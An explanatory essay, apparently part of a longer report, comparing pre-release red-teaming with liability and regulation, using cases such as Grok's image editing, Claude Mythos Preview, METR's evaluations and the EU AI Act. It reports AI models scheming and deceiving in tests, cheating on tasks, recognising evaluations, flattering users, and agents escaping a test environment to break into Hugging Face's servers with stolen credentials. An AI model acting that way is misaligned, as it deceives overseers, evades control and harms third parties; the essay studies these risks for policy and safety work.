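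A more basic limit is that the scheme permits testing but does not require it, so a company can avoid finding out what its model can do by not applying. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. The EU, by contrast, requires safety measures, but its ban does not itself include special permission to test them, so a developer still has to consider each country's criminal law. American developers have also had to work under strict federal laws on child abuse imagery with no general exception for red-teaming. Once the UK defence is working, the EU and the US could copy it.

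The legal risk is a much weaker excuse for not testing how a system treats adults. In a red-teaming guide from Indicator, a former leader of a Google red team tells testers never to make a nude picture of an identifiable person and to use a computer-generated person instead. If a chatbot will undress an invented woman on request, the tester has learned most of what matters without harming anyone.

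### Whether a review would have helped

xAI could have run that test on Grok in a few minutes. Nobody needed unusual foresight, because the public had known about face-swapped pornography for eight years and about DeepNude for six, and xAI had itself released a mode for sexual content. A pre-mortem that began with "our image editor has caused a scandal" would probably have reached the right cause within the hour.

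People had been able to make sexual deepfakes elsewhere for years, but Grok made them much easier to request and posted the results publicly on a large social network. Reviewers could have recommended that Grok refuse to undress people in uploaded photographs, or at least stop posting such edits publicly, without asking xAI to abandon image editing. X introduced limits of this kind within two weeks once under pressure, so they were evidently feasible. If it had done so before release, most of the public images might never have existed.

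It is less certain that xAI would have listened to a red team. Musk promoted the trend, and X's head of product boasted in early January of the highest engagement in the company's history, though without mentioning the images. Vergnolle believes that xAI removed safeguards or never built them because it wanted speed and an edgier product. If she is right, a red team would have told the company something it already knew, and the company would probably have overruled the team unless the team had the power to delay the release.

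The Reddit user of 2017 is a much harder case because an anonymous hobbyist has no employer, review board or launch meeting, and nobody else may know about the software until it is public. DeepNude's creator at least had a product to sell. Asking how buyers might misuse it would have revealed the reason later given for withdrawing it, but nobody was in a position to make the creator ask.

Review could still help one step earlier, at the organisations that publish the general image models offenders adapt. They could remove sexual images and pictures of children from the training data, then test the model by retraining it as an abuser would, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss for biology and hacking. For child abuse imagery, however, this test would mean building the kind of model that the UK has just decided to outlaw, so a developer there would need the authorisation that is not yet available.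 Review also would not stop offenders from using older models they already have.

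## Outside testing of the strongest models, 2024 to 2026

Several companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, publish far more about their testing than xAI did about Grok's image editing. Since 2024, some have also allowed testing by outside evaluators, people or organizations that do not work for the developer. These evaluators have sometimes persuaded a developer to change a model or correct a report, but none has had the power to stop a release.

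### Who tests a new model

Most testing happens inside the company. Staff examine successive versions of the model during training, including one without safeguards. Companies also pay for outside help from subject experts, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, or from workers whom data companies recruit to attack the model.

METR, the non-profit that reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss study, grew out of the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested GPT-4. It studies what a model can do on its own and whether its developers could lose control of it. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, published in June and September 2026.

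Apollo Research, based in London, tests AI models for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goal and hides this from the people in charge of it. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo tested an early version and advised against using it inside or outside the company because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version.

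Governments test models too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, focus on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, the two institutes had jointly tested a model from each company. They can also examine foreign models, as they did with Kimi K3. Both institutes only give advice.

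### What outsiders may see and publish

Outside testers' access varies a great deal. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October it reported a similar three-week test at OpenAI by two people, one of them from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both tests found weaknesses the companies had not known about. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as fairly lightweight.

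Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Akinai Kanehiro (2026), in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reported that the six-person team had company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

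METR took no payment from Anthropic for its largest assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR still needs the company's goodwill for future access, which a developer could reduce if it disliked a report.

Companies usually also keep some control over publication. Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or cut any part of it, although it cut nothing. After METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, its report left out some details, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Lucas Sato of METR said that none of these omissions had affected the conclusions.

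Outside reviews can change what a company tells the public. In the spring of 2026, METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk documents, one on sabotage by its models and one on the automation of research. Both times, METR published a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to revise the document. Correcting a report is easier than changing a release because it doesn't delay anything or lose the company customers.

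### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, test results did change a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes what happened.

1. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether a model might damage the company's own systems before letting staff use it widely.
2. The model passed this review, and an early version went into internal use on 24 February.
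3. In tests, it could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no repair exists.
4. Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the general public. It gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, and its terms limited them to cybersecurity work.

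The company reasoned that defenders and attackers can use the same skill. A general release would have given both groups the model at the same time. If the organisations that maintain software get it first, they can repair flaws before criminals have an equally good tool.

Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested Mythos Preview for hacking, loss of control, weapons and manipulation. Anthropic says it used their results in its overall risk assessment, but that its own testing led it to restrict the model. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can act on what it learns before release, but weaker evidence that outside testers influence such decisions.

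Anthropic says in a footnote to the card that the decision did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling severe risks. The card's summary of the risk assessment under that policy covers chemical and biological weapons, models that act against people's intentions, and AI that speeds up research. Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from all of these as low or very low. The summary does not cover hacking, the danger that led Anthropic to hold the model back.

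Some critics read the footnote as an admission that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. A more charitable reading is that the policy deals with catastrophes, and that Anthropic used ordinary judgement about a serious but smaller danger. On either reading, the policy has a weakness, because it would not have prevented the company's leaders from selling the model to everyone.

In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz approved of the decision and compared it with OpenAI's delay in releasing its GPT-2 language model in 2019. He said that delay was reasonable at the time, even though GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. OpenAI had acted on a general worry about what people might do with generated text, whereas Anthropic could point to working attacks. Calling a product too dangerous to sell may also be good advertising, but Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for a time, and software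 makers could check the flaws it cited as evidence.

The restriction only briefly limited what the public could use. A few months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the best publicly available model. By December, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in AISI's simulated attacks. Anthropic gave defenders a head start of some months, but it had not asked whether to build such a model at all. The card presents the restricted release as a way to learn while the company developed its next public models.

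Anthropic's staff had also been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the system card came out, and the 24-hour review was the only check of its kind before wide internal use. METR had warned in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that testing before release was not enough to manage the risk. A model can damage its developer's systems or be stolen while only staff are using it. Anthropic reports in the card that it found problems in its safety processes after staff had started using the model.

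### When the tests are too easy, too short or too obvious

METR struggled to measure Mythos Preview because few of its tasks were long enough. It normally estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR said that estimates in that range were unstable and declined to give precise ones. Engineers have the same problem when a test rig cannot pull hard enough to break a wing, because they learn only the wing's minimum strength.

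Anthropic had a similar problem. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of whether AI could automate research had "saturated", meaning models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them. METR has since built harder tasks, and by November it could measure time horizons of up to 27 hours in public models. But it found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, so tests twice as long as the current limit would be useful for less than four months.

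Models can also detect that they are being tested and may then behave better than they would with real users, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence. Apollo had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's system card. The model's outputs described the situation as an apparent test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's intentions without substantial further experiments. Apollo had received the model in late January, shortly before the February release, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

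A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The Mythos Preview card has sections on measuring this recognition from the model's internal activity, and on what happens when researchers suppress that activity. Only the developer or someone with similar access can do this work. A tester who can only type questions and read answers has to judge the model by its behaviour alone.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating on tasks but made it seem unlikely that the model was deliberately doing badly. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether anything about the model or its training made the results misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, though METR had to trust OpenAI to answer honestly. METR expected that extending the approach to stronger models would take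 considerably more work.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, takes the criticism further. She points out that nobody has settled on a way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. She therefore thinks talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. An auditor checks a claim against a standard, and the companies seldom make claims about risk that are precise enough to check.

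### How fast AI was speeding up research

Anthropic's policy sets an unusually precise threshold for research acceleration, which AI crosses by "compressing two years of progress into one", or doubling the company's rate of progress. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to test each generation of models before the next. In April, Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold because it attributed the model's unusual gains to other causes. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

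In August, the company published a 186-page risk report. In the public version, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

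METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's statement was true, and the company had a reason to think the real figure was lower. But readers could easily have assumed a figure like 1.5, and would not have known that Anthropic itself thought the threshold might have been crossed.

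METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company's main conclusion, that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, which METR thought was plausible.

METR published its own estimate on the same day, 5 November. Its staff had worked on it for more than eleven weeks, with effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself or ask to do so.

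The main measurement uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to such tests than its competitors' models.

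From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and not everyone on the team agreed. The conclusion applies to tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, so progress on more open-ended work could be slower.

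METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate went from 1 to 2, for example, AI would have added 0.8 and everything else 0.2. This estimate is much less certain than the index figure. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. In informal polls, they said on average that the company's best model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish.

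### The evidence the public did not get

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it included a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

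Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's reason is fairly good, since anyone worried about the pace of AI research should not want research methods to spread. But the same information is commercially valuable to Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redaction served each purpose.

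The formal terms are a poor guide to how much the public learns. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, but it redacted far more from the November assessment, probably because METR had seen far more that was worth keeping secret.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Letting legislators or a regulator read the redacted material in confidence would address Anthropic's worry about competitors, provided they kept it secret, but other scientists would still be unable to check the analysis.

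Mowshowitz also quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the company said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, though Anthropic may have been about to reach the same conclusion.

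### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

By 2 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation. A week later, OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company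 called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers describe the dismissals differently. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job and that he was told he was fired for how he had done it, without further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

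The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and the researchers have an obvious interest in how people see their conduct. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can do sincere safety work and still break a confidentiality rule.

The case matters for outside testing whichever account is more accurate. METR's assessment at Anthropic relied on staff who could explain the internal figures, and a company can give evaluators access while its employees are too nervous to tell them much. If OpenAI's rules allowed some conversations with METR and forbade others, its staff need to know exactly which are allowed. The cooperation did not publicly end, and on 22 October METR published its test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, though the work may have taken place before the dismissals.

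### The European AI Act

Outside evaluators have mostly depended on voluntary access. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which Anthropic and other companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, is only a pledge. The European Union has made testing a legal duty.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply.

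The European Commission's enforcement powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duty did. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. However, developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

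The Act also lets developers do the adversarial testing themselves. A code of practice to help them comply was published in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter also promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They may skip this if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

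The second exception is understandable because few organisations can do this work, but developers could use it as an excuse when evaluators are busy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. The developer still chooses its evaluator, and the code does not give that evaluator a vote on release. METR provides technical help to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so the regulator has access to some of the same expertise.

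### The bills before Congress

The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. The news site Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), describes three major proposals. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the strictest release rule, as developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also includes a power to block releases but sets no binding federal safety standards. Without a standard, a regulator would have to argue in each case about what counts as dangerous.

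The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The draft fits the Mythos case best. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered the six weeks in which Anthropic's staff were already using the model, but an evaluator inside the company might have seen the problem as it arose. Government evaluators could also read the kind of evidence Anthropic redacted, without publishing it.

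Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the doubling rate METR measured continued for that long, models would by then complete tasks about 32 times as long as they do now.

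## What testing before release and remedies afterwards can each achieve

The cases so far range from grant proposals to products with hundreds of millions of users. The last column of the table covers only harm that became public.

| Case | Who tested | Stage | What they found | What followed | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford research grants, first year | University panel | Proposal | New risks on 26 of 35 small proposals | All 41 projects funded, some after changes | Unknown, as nobody has checked |
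| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | 38 scientists | Before anyone could build them | A possible threat to much of life | Advice to stop | Nothing, as they don't exist |
| Washington online voting, 2010 | University of Michigan team | Days before real voting | Almost complete control of the server | Online ballot return dropped | Nothing |
| Swiss online voting, 2019 | Public attackers and independent code readers | Before the new system's first use | Three critical flaws | Withdrawal, redesign, return in 2023 | One flaw in the older system for three years; 2,048 unreadable votes in 2026 |
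| GPT-4, 2023 | More than 50 outside experts | After main training | Dangerous advice, deception, bias | Release with more safeguards | Jailbreaks |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI staff, with outside reviewers | Finished model | Danger near or below that of a closed model | Weights published | Unknown, and nobody can recall the copies |
| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | OpenAI staff and a user trial | Just before full release | Good ratings, but some testers uneasy | Release, then withdrawal within days | Flattering advice to a very large public |
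| Grok image editing, 2025–26 | No relevant test publicly known | None known | Nothing known | Release, then restrictions | Two to three million sexualised images, by estimate |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic, with outside groups | During and after training | Attacks on unknown software flaws | Access for selected organisations only | Faults in safety processes, found during staff use |

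Testers usually found problems, and the organisation usually went ahead after making changes. But the two voting authorities cancelled their plans, and Anthropic temporarily gave up general sales of a model.

Choosing what to test seems to matter at least as much as testing it thoroughly, because much of the harm that testing missed was in areas the testers weren't examining. OpenAI's safety tests concentrated on forbidden instructions, but the problem with the April update was that it flattered people. The Swiss testers were not allowed to test the cantons' systems, and a canton was later unable to decrypt its votes.

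Some cases don't fit this pattern. The Swiss intrusion test covered the right system and still missed critical flaws that other people found by reading the code. OpenAI knew about jailbreaks before it released GPT-4 but could not eliminate them.

The table can't give a success rate for either approach, because people write about products that failed in public or that somebody broke spectacularly, not about those that a red team quietly repaired. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, gives a broader but cruder measure from a survey by the trade publication VentureBeat. Of the respondents who test AI before release, 42% said that failures had slipped past their tests, and about half of those failures reached customers. Some of the other 58% may have had failures they didn't notice.

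### Why a clean test can miss rare failures

Suppose testers try a product *n* times, choosing the uses at random and independently, and nothing goes wrong. If each use fails with probability *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out therefore satisfies

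(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so this gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 5,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/5,000, or 0.06%. Over 10 million uses, that would mean up to 6,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but 5,000 trials are too few to show it.

Testers would need 30 million trials without a failure, three times the number of uses, to have the same confidence that 10 million uses would bring no more than one failure on average. A small test is also likely to miss a rare fault. If a product fails once in 100,000 uses, 5,000 trials have only about a 5% chance of showing the fault, while 10 million uses would produce about 100 failures.

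Red-team members look where they expect trouble and learn from each attempt, so the 3/n rule, which assumes random trials, does not apply to their results. Their attempts often reveal more than the same number of random ones. The Michigan team took control of Washington's server by hiding a command in the name of a ballot file. Millions of ordinary voters might never have uploaded such a file, but an attacker needed to do it only once. If able attackers with enough time find nothing, that is better evidence that a system can withstand deliberate attack than the same number of random trials without a failure.

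A red team that finds no failures can't put a numerical upper limit on the failure rate, because 5,000 attempts on one weak spot reveal very little about the others. A red team's success rate is also a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter failures. In Gray Swan's contest, 3.4% of attacks on AI agents worked, which doesn't mean that agents fail in 3.4% of normal tasks.

### Forecasting from near misses

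A method from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, gets more information out of a small test. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that it refuses today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues therefore measure how likely each question is to produce the harmful answer, even if it has not done so yet. They then make a forecast in four steps:

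1. They estimate this probability, *p*, for every question in the test.
2. They pick the ten questions with the highest probabilities and convert each *p* into a score, *s* = −log(−log p).
3. They fit a straight line, log(1/n) = a × s + b, where 1/n is the share of questions that score at least *s*.
4. They extend the line to the much larger number of questions expected after release, and read off how risky the worst of them will probably be.

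The method works like watching how far a wing bends before it breaks, where an ordinary test records only whether it broke.

The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on the company's own models with questions about how to make 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. For the riskiest single question, 72% of forecasts were that close across all the test sizes they tried. The method underestimated this risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer feel safe.

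The team also used multiple-choice questions to test whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler model.

Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single question is very risky. If each of 50,000 questions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or more than 99%.

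Because the forecasts can be off by a factor of ten, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. That is accurate enough to alert a developer that a clean test result may be misleading, but too rough for a strict pass mark. The team checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas people send popular models billions of questions a day. The forecasts also assume that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release, but attackers change their questions when the old ones fail. The method also covers only behaviours that someone has chosen to measure, so OpenAI could not have used it to predict flattery while the company had no release test for it.

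### Harms that appear only at scale or over time

Enough random trials will eventually reveal a rare failure if the failure shows up in a single answer. Other harms build up over many replies that each seem harmless. One flattering reply from a chatbot is pleasant, and a million separate replies would look much the same, but flattery every evening for months harms the person receiving it. To detect this, a tester has to follow people for that long or find a good way to simulate it.

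Other harms depend on how many people use a product. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant. If one employer uses it, the applicant can go elsewhere, but if most employers use it, the program will reject them for most jobs. A test at one company would show the same error rate in both situations.

Red-teaming is weak at finding unknown and chronic risks. Hicks, Guest and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks*, report that participants in a workshop held to inform the British government saw this as its main limitation, though they thought it useful for known risks. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) goes further and argues that even sophisticated lists of risks can't reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in use, so the law should put more emphasis on remedies. The argument is sound for effects like those of the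 hiring program, but it is a poor excuse for the flattery or the Grok images, since people had described both kinds of harm years before.

### The case for learning from release

If some harms appear only in use, people can learn about them only by using the product. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Adam Thierer (2016), then at the market-oriented Mercatus Center, builds a general policy on this idea. He argues that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they arise, and that anyone who wants a restriction should have to justify it.

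He argues that people learn from experience, including mistakes, and have usually found ways to adapt to new technology. He also argues that officials who plan for every imaginable disaster block the best outcomes too, leaving the public with fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. He thinks that social pressure, education and existing law, especially the courts, nearly always work better than a system of permits. One of his examples is the genetic testing company 23andMe. In 2013 US regulators ordered it to stop marketing health information with its $99 home kit, and they later allowed it to give customers only limited results.

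The people harmed by a delay are also hard to identify. A patient who dies because a treatment arrived a year late seldom knows that the delay was the cause, and news reports can't identify the patient. An article in Communications of the ACM applies this argument to AI and warns that excessive caution could deprive people of life-saving benefits. It adds that people can imagine disasters more easily than the good a new technology might do.

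Suppose a diagnostic system would prevent 100 deaths a month. Delaying its release for a three-month review would lead to 300 deaths that the system could have prevented. If a hidden fault would kill 3,000 people before anyone corrected it, the review would save more lives than the delay loses only if it reduced the chance of that happening by more than 10 percentage points. Many reviews probably don't reduce the risk that much.

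OpenAI defends a more cautious version, which it calls "iterative deployment". According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Releasing systems step by step shows the company how people misuse them, gives society time to adapt, and delivers the benefits sooner. This argument is stronger than OpenAI's commercial interest in it may suggest. A developer that kept its models secret for five years and then released the strongest would have learned little about how people use them, and everyone else would have had no time to prepare.

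*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its staff a model designed to work on long tasks, which then failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and then restored limited access. Because the users were OpenAI's own staff, the example supports learning from use in stages but does not show that the public has to be the first to try a product.

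Thierer's case is also weaker against red-teaming than against government permits. He objects to making inventors ask officials for permission, but a company can appoint its own critics without official permission, and he encourages companies to design for safety and privacy voluntarily. Testing would also have caused only short delays in the worst cases, of minutes for Grok and a few days for the April update.

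### Harms that nobody can undo

Learning about a fault after release helps only if someone can correct it. In the example of the diagnostic system, 3,000 people die before doctors correct the fault. If nobody could correct it, the deaths would not stop at 3,000, and a much longer review before release would be worthwhile. Mirror bacteria or an open-weight model might cause harm that nobody could correct.

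Thierer accepts that precaution can be necessary when a careful comparison of costs and benefits supports it. But he asks for "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm" before governments restrict a technology. Taken literally, this rule would stop governments from restricting work on mirror bacteria until the bacteria had escaped, so his allowance for precaution is the better guide in this case.

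Smaller harms can be just as permanent for the person who suffers them. A court can award money to a family but can't bring back a child, and a platform can't delete a fake from a stranger's computer. A company may learn from its mistake, but other people usually suffer most from it, and they may never have agreed to take part. Women could appear in the Grok pictures without being users.

Gradual release reduces this problem if the first group is small and the company can withdraw the product quickly. The April update had reached everyone before OpenAI recognised that it flattered users. If the first stage had been longer and staff had watched for the right signs, far fewer people would have received it.

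### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared rules that apply before an accident with lawsuits that follow one. He named four factors that determine which is better.

Liability works well when a company understands its product's risks better than the authorities do, because the company can choose its own precautions and pays damages if they are too weak. If the authorities know more about the risks, they should set the rules.

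A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages above that amount has little effect on it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of this from environmental law, and that compulsory insurance can help.

Victims may not know who harmed them, or that anyone did, which makes a lawsuit less likely. A company that expects to escape most claims has less reason to be careful.

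**Administrative cost.** Liability costs nothing to administer until someone is hurt, whereas inspectors have to check safe companies as well as dangerous ones. But if injuries lead to a thousand separate trials, those can cost far more than administering one rule.

Together, two of these factors can remove most of the incentive. Suppose a company with $100 million could cause $1 billion of harm, and victims would successfully sue half the time. If the accident happens, the company expects to lose $50 million, a twentieth of the damage. A precaution that costs $2 million and lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point would save society $10 million on average but save the company only $500,000, so a company that cared only about money would not take it.

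Shavell concluded that societies had been broadly sensible in leaving typical accidents mainly to the courts and regulating serious dangers to health and the environment. Extreme harm from AI would belong in the regulated group. An article in Noema points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance.

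### ChatGPT and the nudify websites

For ChatGPT, the four factors support a mix of liability and required testing. OpenAI knows far more than any regulator about its training methods and its users, which favours liability. It can probably pay damages for individual deaths, and bereaved families have a strong reason to sue and often have the conversations as evidence. But someone who left a good job after months of flattery will probably never sue, and may not even blame the chatbot. Litigation is also slow and expensive, while running a flattery test before each update would cost OpenAI very little. Lawsuits therefore work better for deaths than for the more common, less visible harm, for which a required test would make more sense.

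Liability can also make a company's superior knowledge less useful. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the threat of lawsuits gives AI developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks. A red team's report could become the plaintiffs' best evidence that the company knew about a risk. This is a serious problem for ethical red-teaming, which depends on people writing down their concerns.

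The type of liability affects a company's incentive to test. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so its lawyers can tell managers that thorough testing will help in court. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Either would ruin the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer way. Negligence gives it some reason, because a jury might excuse a careful company.

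By these factors, lawsuits are a poor remedy for the harm done by nudify websites. The operators have no special knowledge of the danger, because everyone knows what the product does. Many are small or anonymous, so victims have little prospect of collecting damages. A woman may never learn that someone made a picture of her, let alone which site they used. Suing each site is expensive, and new ones keep appearing. A general ban is better suited to these conditions, as are duties on app stores and payment companies, which are easy to find and can pay.

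### Using both

Shavell argues in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. In his model, regulators make mistakes because they know too little, and liability is too weak because some injurers escape suit or can't pay. For ChatGPT, using both could mean that the law requires a minimum set of tests before release, and courts can still hold the company responsible for harm those tests did not cover.

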